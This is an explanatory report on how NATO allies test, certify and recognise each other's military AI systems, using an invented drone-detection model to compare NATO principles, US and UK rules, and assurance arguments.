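# How Allied States Certify and Trust Each Other's Military AI Systems

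## What allies share, and what each has to take on trust

Military allies have long used some of each other's equipment, and over decades they have written common standards to make it work together, such as data formats, air defence procedures and requirements for aircraft. They have far fewer such standards for artificial intelligence. Each state tests and approves its own military AI by its own rules. A state that wants to use an ally's AI system usually cannot inspect its inner workings, and has to decide how far to rely on tests it did not run.

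In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, the British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, describes how a commander could receive contradictory reports from two member states that each ran imagery through a national AI model. Each model was trained on its own country's images, labelled according to that country's conventions. The commander would have to decide which report to use and how much confidence to place in it. Each of NATO's 32 members currently makes its own rules for AI, and Lynch thinks no member can solve the problem alone.

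The same difficulty is easier to see in a smaller, invented case. One state, the supplying state, has a model that detects small drones in video. An ally, the receiving state, wants to connect the model to its air defence command system, so that when a camera at the edge of an airfield picks up a quadcopter, an operator gets an alert and can decide what to do. The supplying state is willing to let its ally use the model, but will not share the training imagery or the numbers inside the model that training produced. The receiving state can only send video in and read detections out, either through a sealed computer at its own site or over a link to computers that the supplier runs.

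### How pictures turn into behaviour

An AI component is a trained model and the software around it, built into a larger military system. Here the software cuts the video into frames, feeds them to the model, and passes the model's outputs to the command system.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how developers let a model learn a procedure from many examples, with a correction whenever it gets one wrong. For the drone model, people first label the training data, marking one patch as a drone and another as a gull, instead of writing a rule for what a drone looks like. The model starts with more or less arbitrary weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a picture into an answer. It produces a guess, and the training software measures how far the guess is from the label and adjusts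 the weights slightly to make the same mistake a little less likely. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights, which then determine what the model does with any new frame. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model.

So a model's behaviour depends heavily on the images it was trained on. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Avengers AI Labs, a collection run by Ukraine's defence ministry. It holds about 5 million images and video frames from cameras and infrared sensors, showing tanks, artillery, infantry, and attack and reconnaissance drones. A model trained on them would have seen many examples relevant to a Ukrainian field, but might have seen very few relevant to a Norwegian fjord in sleet unless someone had added such footage.

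A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, and according to the guidebook, they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. An engineer with full access to them cannot look up how the model treats a drone in front of trees, and mostly has to run the model to find out. Access does help in other ways, such as allowing engineers to use mathematical methods to put a bound on the worst error for some models.

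### Why a shell is easier to vouch for

Nobody needs to test an artillery gun at every range. The US Department of Defense points out that such a weapon's performance envelope fits in a few lines: minimum and maximum range, required precision, and maximum rate of fire. Inside the envelope, behaviour changes smoothly, so if the shells land close enough at 10 kilometres and at 14, testers have good reason to expect the same at 12. Engineers also know in advance where problems are likely, and testers check those conditions. For example, shells and aircraft can behave erratically near the speed of sound, and a two-way voice link becomes much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

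Usually no theory predicts where a learned model will fail. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and failures can occur in the middle of the operating envelope as well as at its edge. The drone model might detect a quadcopter at 400 metres and at 800 metres but miss it at 600 because the rotors line up with a row of poplars. Testers usually sample a range of points and estimate performance between them statistically, which tends to make such a model look more predictable than it is. Repeating a failed trial may also be inconclusive, because the tester cannot recreate the same pixels.

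Models have some advantages over shells. They do not wear out, and a tester can run one on a million frames for less than a day on a firing range costs. But a million frames that resemble the place where the model will work cost more to obtain. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

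According to the same study, air crews accept a new aircraft with confidence because the test community has earned their trust over 70 years of flight testing. AI testers do not yet have such a record, even with their own country's crews, and an ally's crews presumably have even less reason to trust them.

### Testing, assurance, certification, recognition

Testing measures how well a model performs on a particular set of data. In work on Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, one developer built a system that scores competing models on images held back from training. Each score shows how many of the objects in those images a model found. The National Academies say the system cut the time for an evaluation from months to hours.

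Assurance is the evidence and argument that connect such a number to a decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025, mostly from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE) defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve what its users intend, within a defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. For the drone model, the argument might run like this: The model found 95% of the drones in these trials. The trials resemble our airfields in daylight. When the model misses a drone, the radar usually catches it. So operators can rely on the two together by day. The trial result supports only the first step, and somebody has to find evidence for the rest.

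Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a stated requirement. On 29 April 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority issued a certificate for the Protector, a large uncrewed aircraft made by the American company General Atomics. According to ASDNews' *UK Certifies Protector As 1st of Its Kind RPA* (2025), the certificate clears the aircraft to fly without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas. The certificate covers airworthiness, and would not show whether an AI model on board could tell a drone from a gull. A system that uses AI may need several certificates, and the US guidebook lists safety, cybersecurity and interoperability (whether systems can exchange data and work together) among them.

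Recognition means that one state accepts another's work in place of its own. Suppose the supplying state has flown drones past its cameras in snow to measure how often the system detects them. If the receiving state enters those detection rates in its own approval file instead of repeating the trial, it has recognised its ally's test data. It could go further and accept the ally's conclusions, or accept the whole certificate and do no testing of its own.

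### Who signs, and what NATO can ask for

Certification is national because national law assigns it to national authorities. In Italy, the law makes the Ministry of Defence responsible for certifying and registering military aircraft, and decrees of 2010 and 2013 assign this work to one directorate, which can set and enforce the rules (Italian Ministry of Defence, 2024). NATO has no equivalent power over its members' equipment.

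NATO relied on Italy to certify the Global Hawk surveillance drones it bought for common use. The Aviationist's *NATO's RQ-4D Global Hawk Remotely Piloted Aircraft Gets Military Type Certification* (2019) reports that NATO's managers received the mandatory airworthiness certificate from an Italian directorate, which had worked on it with the US Air Force. The aircraft are on Italy's military register (Italian Ministry of Defence, 2019). NATO could still set its own performance requirements, as any buyer can, and planned to check the fleet against them after certification.

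NATO relies mainly on common standards for equipment that its members own. With Protector, for example, an American firm built the aircraft, NATO members had agreed the airworthiness standard, and a British authority decided that the aircraft met it. The standards for AI are less developed. NATO's AI strategy, which also contains its six principles for responsible use, calls for testing and assurance through "NATO and/or national certification procedures", which allows each state to keep using its own. In the later version of the strategy, NATO is working towards a "baseline recommendation" of best practice in testing and certification. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) is a forum that helps members put the principles into practice.

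A recommendation can still bind in practice. For example, a small state whose command system accepts only one data format has little choice about using that format. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, argues that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

### Why the data and weights stay at home

Allies share a great deal of data. When NATO (2026) announced that its Maven Smart System, a command system that uses AI, had reached full technical capability, the official responsible for digital matters spoke of sharing data securely "while respecting national sovereignty". States tend to keep training imagery and model weights under national control, for reasons that have little to do with distrust of the particular ally.

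Secrecy is one reason allies limit what they share. Drone footage can reveal where the cameras were, how well they see, and who was nearby. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that even companies from Britain, a close partner, may use the Avengers imagery only inside a secure perimeter and may not download it. Ukraine also removes identities and delays release to avoid endangering people still fighting. Sharing a model's weights carries a different risk. Camouflage that would not confuse a person can defeat an image-recognition model, and an enemy with a stolen copy of the model could take its time searching for a pattern that works.

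Export law is another reason. Control lists cover military goods and the software and technology for them. Brockmann explains that a model can be controlled as software if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, or as technology if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. States read these phrases differently. Brockmann also observes that a data set made to order is easier to classify than a general-purpose one, which suggests that a drone recogniser built for air defence is a likely candidate for control. For American companies, Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats the status of training data and weights under US arms-export rules as a more complex question than the status of hardware, which is now familiar. Engineers who are unsure whether sending a file counts as an arms export will probably not send it.

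Commercial property rights can also limit sharing, because the supplying state may not have the material to give. The US Department of Defense warns its test teams that the data rights in a traditional contract might not cover the training data or the features of the model. A government can therefore buy a component, field it and offer it to an ally without having seen the data the contractor used to train it.

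Germany has already struggled to certify an ordinary aircraft, partly because documents were missing. In 2007 it signed a 430-million-euro contract for the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone based on the American Global Hawk. DW's *Chronicle* (2013) reports that by 2009 military inspectors were complaining about the lack of approved construction documents, and that by late 2011 the defence ministry expected flight permits to cost another 500 to 600 million euros, more than the original contract. The minister stopped the project in May 2013, with documents missing for some 120 components. Press reports at the time, summarised by OSW (2013), a Warsaw research centre, attributed the trouble partly to the manufacturer's unwillingness to hand over sensitive technical data, and also mentioned the lack of an automatic anti-collision system. The manufacturers called the reports of excessive certification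 costs inaccurate.

Germany could in principle have recreated the missing data by running its own tests, at a cost that DW put in the hundreds of millions. Testing would help less with a learned model, because it can measure how the model did on the frames the testers had but can't recover what was in the training set.

### Four questions inside "do we trust it?"

The receiving state has to answer four questions about the drone model, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

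1. Does it work in our conditions?
2. Is the fielded version the tested one?
3. Was it built, and will it be used, within our rules?
4. Will it stay available?

The obvious worry for a receiving state is whether a system will perform as well in its own conditions. Antoniuk reports Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that systems trained on its data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. A receiving state could not assume the same figure for its own airfields, where the weather, cameras and birds are different. As Stanley-Lockman (2021) notes in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, current methods validate deep-learning systems only for the context in which they were assessed. The receiving state therefore checks which conditions the supplier's certificate covers, looks for test evidence it can obtain by agreement or from shared NATO ranges, tests the model from outside with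 its own footage, and tries it alongside the other national systems it has to work with.

A good test result holds only for the configuration tested, meaning the exact version of the model, software, hardware and settings. Developers often retrain models, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". If the supplier installs an improved model after the test, the measured detection rates describe the old model, and the receiving state may not notice the change if the computer is sealed. The state needs a way to check which model is running, and to repeat the check after every update.

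A model that performs perfectly can still be unusable if it doesn't fit the receiving state's rules. Stanley-Lockman warns that when allies build decision aids on different legal, doctrinal and policy assumptions, coalitions risk fielding systems that partners cannot use. For example, the supplying state might let detections cue a gun directly, while the receiving state requires an operator to confirm each one. The two states need to compare their principles and national rules before they examine technical evidence. Test footage doesn't show how the supplier collected and labelled its imagery, so for that the receiving state depends on the certificate and whatever further access it can negotiate.

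The supplier can also change its mind about what it shares. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful American AI models that summer, in the same week that it lifted export controls on two of them. Those are general-purpose commercial models, but a supplier could make the same kind of decision about a drone recogniser that runs on the supplier's computers, or in a sealed box that needs the supplier's updates. The receiving state can ask for notice periods and continued support when it chooses an agreement. Before it accepts the component, it also has to plan how its air defences would work without it.

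## Agreeing on principles: NATO's six and the national rules beside them

The supplying state and the receiving state do share one text on how to build and use the drone model. In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed six Principles of Responsible Use as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. Members committed to follow them for the AI applications they "develop and consider for deployment". The commitment therefore covers the receiving state as soon as it considers connecting the model to its air defences, and that state can't rely on the supplier alone to follow the principles.

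NATO asks for the following:

1. Lawfulness. States keep their development and use of AI within the law, both national and international. That includes human rights law and international humanitarian law (the body of rules on conduct in war), "as applicable".
2. Responsibility and accountability. People develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and some human is clearly responsible for it.
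3. Explainability and traceability. Applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through methods, sources and procedures that someone can review. Verification, assessment and validation take place at NATO level, national level or both.
4. Reliability. Each application has "explicit, well-defined use cases". Its safety, security and robustness undergo testing and assurance within those use cases, across its whole life cycle.
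5. Governability. People use the application for its intended functions, with appropriate interaction between human and machine. They can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
6. Bias mitigation. Developers and users take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias, both in applications and in data sets.

None of NATO's six principles contains a number, so someone has to translate them into testable requirements before a tester can use them. NATO calls them a baseline, which leaves members' existing legal obligations unchanged.

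### Two principles a tester could check

Assessing reliability starts with an explicit use case. "Detects drones" is too vague, but a tester could work with "detects a quadcopter between 200 and 800 metres away in daylight, from a fixed camera at an airfield, and alerts the operator within two seconds." The tester can fly quadcopters along measured tracks and count the alerts. The receiving state then has to choose thresholds, since NATO supplies none. It might require the model to detect at least 90 flights in 100, with no more than two false alarms a day across the whole airfield.

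The supplying state might have used a different limit at home, such as one false alarm per million frames. An airfield with 20 cameras, each running at 25 frames per second, produces about 43 million frames a day, so the operator could get 43 false alarms, or roughly one every half hour. The model would pass the supplier's test but produce about twenty times as many false alarms as the receiving state allows, and both states could truthfully claim to have tested it for reliability.

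Robustness and security need their own trials. For robustness, testers can repeat the flights with rain on the lens or heavily compressed video, and for security, with drones painted to confuse the model. Because the principle covers the whole life cycle, they would have to repeat at least some of these trials after each update. The principle covers only the stated use cases, so a model that fails at dusk still complies if the supplier limited its use case to daylight.

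Testing governability takes people as well as drones. In one trial, the tester puts real operators on shift, mixes false alerts with true ones, and counts how often the operators reject the false ones in the time available. In another, the tester deliberately disrupts the system, for example by knocking a camera out of alignment, to see whether it reports a fault or just stops sending detections. In a third, the operator disconnects the model in the middle of an exercise, and the command system has to drop the model's detections within a set time, such as one second, and carry on with radar alone. The receiving state should run this third trial with the link to the supplier cut, to check that it can switch the model off without the supplier's help.

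The receiving state could run all these tests without seeing the weights or the training imagery. Bias mitigation and traceability are harder for it to check because they concern data sets and records that the supplier has not shared.

### Complying and still disagreeing

Three of the six principles use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which NATO does not define. Suppose the supplying state lets detections cue a gun while a supervisor can cancel, and the receiving state requires an operator to confirm each detection. Both states can call their own arrangement appropriate human-machine interaction without breaking the principle.

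NATO's traceability principle does not specify who must be able to do the tracing, a gap that matters more for a sealed component. If the supplying state's auditors can trace every training image to its source, the model is traceable at national level, even if the ally that depends on it cannot trace anything. The words "as applicable" leave a similar gap in the lawfulness principle. Norwegian forces, unlike American forces, answer to the European Court of Human Rights, so the two could lawfully follow different rules on collecting pictures of people near an airfield.

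National principles differ in similar ways. The US Department of Defense adopted five in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's text follows them closely, in places almost word for word, and adds lawfulness. Britain's Ministry of Defence published five in 2022, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Britain covers human control under responsibility and has no separate principle of governability. Human-centricity, which has no direct counterpart in the American list, requires officials to consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. France's defence ministry settled on three principles in 2019: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the continuing responsibility of commanders.

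The differences are clearest where AI is connected to weapons. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, identifies three policy formulations on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". France's defence minister declared in 2019 that France would not entrust a life-or-death decision to a fully autonomous machine.

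The American phrase "in the loop" suggests more human control than US policy requires. A Pentagon official used it to describe the human operator's role under the policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase wrongly implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that humans exercise judgment when they authorise force, before a weapon is deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

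So an American commander who switches on an anti-drone gun for the night may already have exercised the required judgment, while a British commander would have to consider what the context calls for. The French rule might not affect a gun that shoots only at quadcopters, since they carry no one, but it would matter much more if the same model began cueing fire at crewed helicopters.

### A review board and a standard nobody can find

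NATO set up its review board for data and AI, the DARB, in October 2022. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. At the board's first meeting, on 7 February 2023, the representatives included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists, according to NATO (2023).

The board mainly has influence over NATO's own bodies, where people who run AI projects periodically assess how well they follow the six principles. These self-assessments take little effort and may prompt a project leader to think about, say, who can switch the system off. They are weak evidence for anyone else, since the person completing them usually wants the project to go ahead.

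NATO planned its certification standard as a process standard, which covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. For a drone detector, assessors might check whether the team wrote down a use case, recorded where its images came from, tested before release and named someone responsible. They wouldn't need to set a minimum detection rate. A team could follow every step and still produce a detector that misses four drones in ten, as long as it had measured and recorded the miss rate.

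Such a certificate would still be useful to the receiving state, because an independent assessor who had checked the supplier's process could vouch for how the training images were collected and labelled, which outside testing can't show.

NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once NATO issues it, but adoption is optional for member states. NATO expected to finish it by the end of 2023. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, lists the meeting that started the work but no finished standard. Almost three years after the deadline, there is no public sign that NATO has issued it. NATO may have completed a version for internal use, but that would not help a supplier who wants to show an ally a certificate.

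### The 2024 plan for a testing landscape

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. It kept the six principles unchanged and gave more attention to how to check compliance with them. One of its goals is to establish "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks a system goes through before and during use. "Landscape" is a vague term, and the strategy does not create a central authority where suppliers could submit models.

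The plan relies instead on test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that supports start-ups and other innovators. By March 2024 DIANA's network had roughly doubled, to 182 test centres. DIANA works on much more than AI, so these centres may not all be able to assess a drone recogniser.

In the revised strategy, issued three years after the alliance agreed on the principles, NATO wants allied facilities to be able to determine whether an application is safe and follows the principles under a range of technical, procedural and operational conditions. It also acknowledges that it still needs to know more about which services, skilled testers and certification bodies exist. Practical work has since begun at shared ranges, as has the NATO Innovation Badge, a quality mark that falls short of certification.

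### The American memorandum of June 2026

The United States had helped write the shared principles, and in 2026 it changed its own rules. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He also told the department to require vendors to accept any lawful use of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

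Trump's memorandum still requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to put it through TEVV. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is close to NATO's governability. The memorandum's definition of robustness is arguably more demanding than NATO's principle, because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. For example, the owner of a drone model intended for daylight need only test it by day under NATO's wording, but should also test it at dusk under the American definition.

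The memorandum omits or changes other parts of NATO's list. Its four required properties do not include explainability or traceability. The only bias it mentions is "ideological bias", whereas NATO's strategy covers bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. The memorandum requires agencies to follow applicable law and names the US Constitution and civil liberties, but not international humanitarian law, which still binds the United States.

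Allies barely appear in the memorandum. It calls for interoperability "across the national security enterprise", which means among American agencies. Its only instruction about allies is that the secretary of state engage with them and share findings on foreign AI threats. It does not mention NATO's principles. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI, but these are to be published only "where appropriate", so allies may not see all of them. The most serious omission for a receiving state is probably traceability, because the state can't make up for it with its own tests.

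### Who may switch it off

A clause on vendors goes further than anything in NATO's principles. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no commercial entity or adversary can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly violates these policies, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

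The clause came out of a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the company refused to drop two contractual limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what that system may lawfully do.

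Under the clause, a European company that sold the United States a sealed drone recogniser with remote updates would need American approval for each material change. An American component supplied to an ally might contain a subcontractor's commercial model. If the Pentagon ended the subcontractor's contract, the United States would have to replace the model and the ally would have to test the component again.

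Third, the clause protects American forces against their vendors but does not stop the US government or an American company from altering or withdrawing a component that an ally depends on. NATO's governability principle requires that people be able to switch a system off, but it does not require that outsiders be prevented from doing so. A receiving state that wants similar protection would have to negotiate its own clause, covering the supplying government as well as the company.

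### Waiting for Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and required yearly reviews after that. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last reissued it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A model that only alerts an operator falls outside that description, though a system that connects the model directly to a gun may be covered.

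The 2023 directive requires a special review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons, but it exempts some, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks. An anti-drone gun at an airfield fits that description, so an ally receiving one from the United States should ask whether the review took place instead of assuming it did.

The update was due by 3 September 2026. It was still pending in July, when Noah Tan (2026) discussed what it should contain in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No reissued text had become public by early December, so any changes are unknown and the 2023 version is still the latest that allies can read.

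In the debate over revising the directive, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that it cover software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. This would bring more of an air defence command system under the rules, perhaps including a drone recogniser that feeds it.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried about what the Pentagon might remove. He warned that a rushed update that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire against allied forces and harm to civilians in host countries. An adversary might even provoke such an incident to get American forces expelled from a base. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies when it fields autonomous weapons on their territory, and about a week later he had received no answer.

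Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He would still like Congress to protect the human role in law. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, while the House version defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate approach would help allies somewhat, because a law is harder to change than a directive that officials review every year.

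### Europe's complaint and the case for speed

European allies had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would keep complying with the common principles. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a think tank in Tallinn, argues that this assumption no longer holds. It says competition with China led the United States to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. Washington increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans ask how to integrate AI safely, transparently and accountably. The think tank wants European allies to be able to use military AI without the United States and to build an entire AI industry of their own.

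The American case for speed draws heavily on the war in Ukraine. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Russia is already using autonomous drones there and learning from each engagement, and the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. CSIS's analysts write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." A receiving state should take this argument seriously, because its airfield has no drone detector while its lawyers compare definitions of "appropriate".

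The same analysts still want evaluation. They want the military to experiment in training and exercises from the start, and to analyse performance and risk after each mission as it expands a system's autonomy. More of the evidence would then arrive after a system enters use. That works better for a state that owns the system and sees all the mission records than for an ally that cannot inspect it.

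Europeans also somewhat overstate the contrast between American haste and European care. NATO told its review board from the outset not to raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI. In 2025 all the allies endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. In its earlier Responsible AI strategy, the Pentagon presented responsible AI as a way to go faster, expecting the framework to remove uncertainty and hesitancy.

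Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 and says the problem is whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the responsible parts. The text supports him on reliability and human control, but it supports the Tallinn critics on traceability and the small role it gives allies.

American practice also fell short of American principles before the memorandum. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In February 2026 the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and in April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete. An ally therefore can't infer from the American principles that anyone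 checked a particular component against them.

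## Reading the partner's own certificate

The document that comes with the drone model may be only a page or two long, with a version number, a statement that the model meets some requirement, and a signature. Its value to the receiving state depends on the tests and decisions behind it. Even within one country, an official's signature can mean several things.

### What an American approval rests on

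The US Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building a system. The department wants testers involved before a programme formally exists, to check whether anyone has enough relevant data to train the model. In a large programme, senior officials then decide at a series of milestones whether to mature the technology, begin full engineering and start production. Testers inform these decisions with evidence on the quality of the training data, how sharply the model reacts to small changes in its input, and how the whole system performs with the model in it. A drone recogniser might take a quicker route designed for software, where officials decide on each release. The department wants testers to be ready with the same kinds of evidence on any route, but it doesn't expect every assessment at every decision.

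The Pentagon's AI office has a framework for planning these tests, with four overlapping parts. For the drone model, testers would run it alone on labelled frames, watch how operators handle its alerts, and connect it to the air defence command system to see whether detections arrive intact and on time. They would also have a regular crew use the whole system on an airfield while someone flies drones at it. A figure such as "95% of drones detected" could come from the labelled frames alone, and would then omit drones that got through because a tired operator dismissed the alert.

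The department also wants separate results for average and worst-case performance. Sampling a range of conditions gives the average, but testers have to search for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next trial. A tester who sees the model miss a drone in front of poplars would run more trials with poplars. If a certificate gives only an average, the receiving state should ask whether anyone searched for failures.

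Two short documents from the developers would help an ally a great deal. A model card describes what kind of model it is, what it is for and its known shortcomings. A data card describes where the training data came from, when and why it was collected, and how the developers processed it. A data card could show that all the footage came from one summer at one base, without revealing the footage itself. The department calls these cards best practice, so an ally can't assume they exist.

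No single American official signs for the AI. Each part of the Defense Department decides who accredits a model and its data, meaning who accepts them for a specific use. A safety evaluator, typically the manager of the tests, issues the safety release that allows service members to take part in trials. Autonomous weapons may also need senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the first. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. An ally told that the Pentagon has "approved" a component should therefore ask who approved it and for what use.

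If a model keeps learning after delivery, testers have to repeat earlier tests and recheck both its worst-case and average performance. The under secretary for research is responsible for monitoring systems for changes that may require more testing. The Pentagon does this work internally, so an ally would need an agreement to be sure of receiving the results.

### Britain's rules, and how far they bind

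Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do, and it ties the level of approval to the risk. Officials rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of ethical harm:

- For a minor or moderate risk, the part of the ministry that runs the project can approve it.
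- A major risk goes to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- A severe or critical risk goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

The rating covers the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose British officials rate the drone model as a moderate risk because a good radar covers the same airfield and an operator confirms each alert. An ally with an older radar would face a higher risk from the same model, so the British rating would not transfer. Ratings also depend on how the model is used. Any AI involved in the use of force gets special attention, so connecting the model to a gun could send it to a more senior official.

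JSP 936 requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model independently. The team must show how the model performs across its certified conditions and at their edges, and that it behaves safely when an input falls outside them. Each model must also come with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. This last requirement is the most useful to an ally, because a British supplier should already have a list of failures to share, even if parts of it are secret.

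Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy when Britain is the receiving state. The organisation's executive board also sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. Britain wants as much confidence in AI from outside as in its own, so its teams may have to do extra assurance work where a supplier's evidence falls short. An ally's certificate can therefore contribute evidence, but it does not replace the British decision.

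After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. A model retrained to recognise fixed-wing drones may get worse at recognising quadcopters, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the model moves to different hardware, the team must analyse the differences. Staff must also monitor performance in use. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

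The ministry's cover note calls the publication in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Teams can "tailor" requirements that don't suit a particular system if they assess the added risk. A receiving state should therefore ask for the list of tailored and unmet requirements along with the certificate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" has not yet become concrete contract terms, although a model that tested well can fail six months later. There has been some progress on guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from Britain's Defence AI Centre that indicates what evidence the ministry expects from developers and suppliers.

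### A European paper that nobody has to follow

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* has much less force than JSP 936. The agency published this white paper on 9 May 2025 as "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry. Staff of Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra, all arms suppliers, helped write it, as did officials from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries. The agency does not sign certificates under it, so approval stays with each member state.

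The white paper proposes an acquisition process that includes assessing the risks that AI adds and the risk that remains. Its development cycle covers engineering on the host platform, where developers build the model, and on the target platform, the equipment that will run it in service. For updates, it discusses incremental qualification, in which a system receives approval in steps as it develops. If a supplier cites the white paper, its ally learns which ideas the supplier followed but still has to find out whether any authority checked the result.

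The agency also recommends that defence organisations manage a transition towards more runtime assurance, in which software monitors a model while it works. The US Department of Defense describes a common design in which a monitor checks whether the current input resembles the model's training data and, if it doesn't, hands the task to a simpler, more dependable alternative. In thick fog, for example, the monitor might stop using the drone model and rely on radar to watch the airfield. This is attractive to a receiving state, which would depend less on tests done before delivery. But the monitor then needs testing too, because it has to recognise unfamiliar conditions in time, and the alternative has to be good enough when it takes over.

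### From test results to a conclusion

An assurance case puts the reasoning from test results to a decision in writing, as a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. In the United States, it forms part of the basis for the safety certificates that operational tests require. A short one for the drone model could look like this:

- Claim: by day, no more than 1 quadcopter in 100 reaches the airfield without an alert from either the model or the radar.
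- Evidence from the cameras: in 1,000 daylight trial flights, the model missed 50 quadcopters, or 5%.
- Evidence from the radar: in a separate trial, the radar missed 10% of quadcopters.
- Argument: a quadcopter gets through only if both miss it, and 10% of 5% is 0.5%, which is below the limit.

The conclusion may be wrong even if the evidence is accurate. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model and the radar miss different drones for unrelated reasons, but a quadcopter flying low in front of trees may be hard for both to detect. Suppose the radar ran during the same 1,000 flights and missed 20 of the 50 drones that the model missed. Then 2% of the drones got through, which is twice the limit. An engineer couldn't see this problem in a certificate that gave only the two detection rates, but would probably notice it within minutes if the certificate included the argument.

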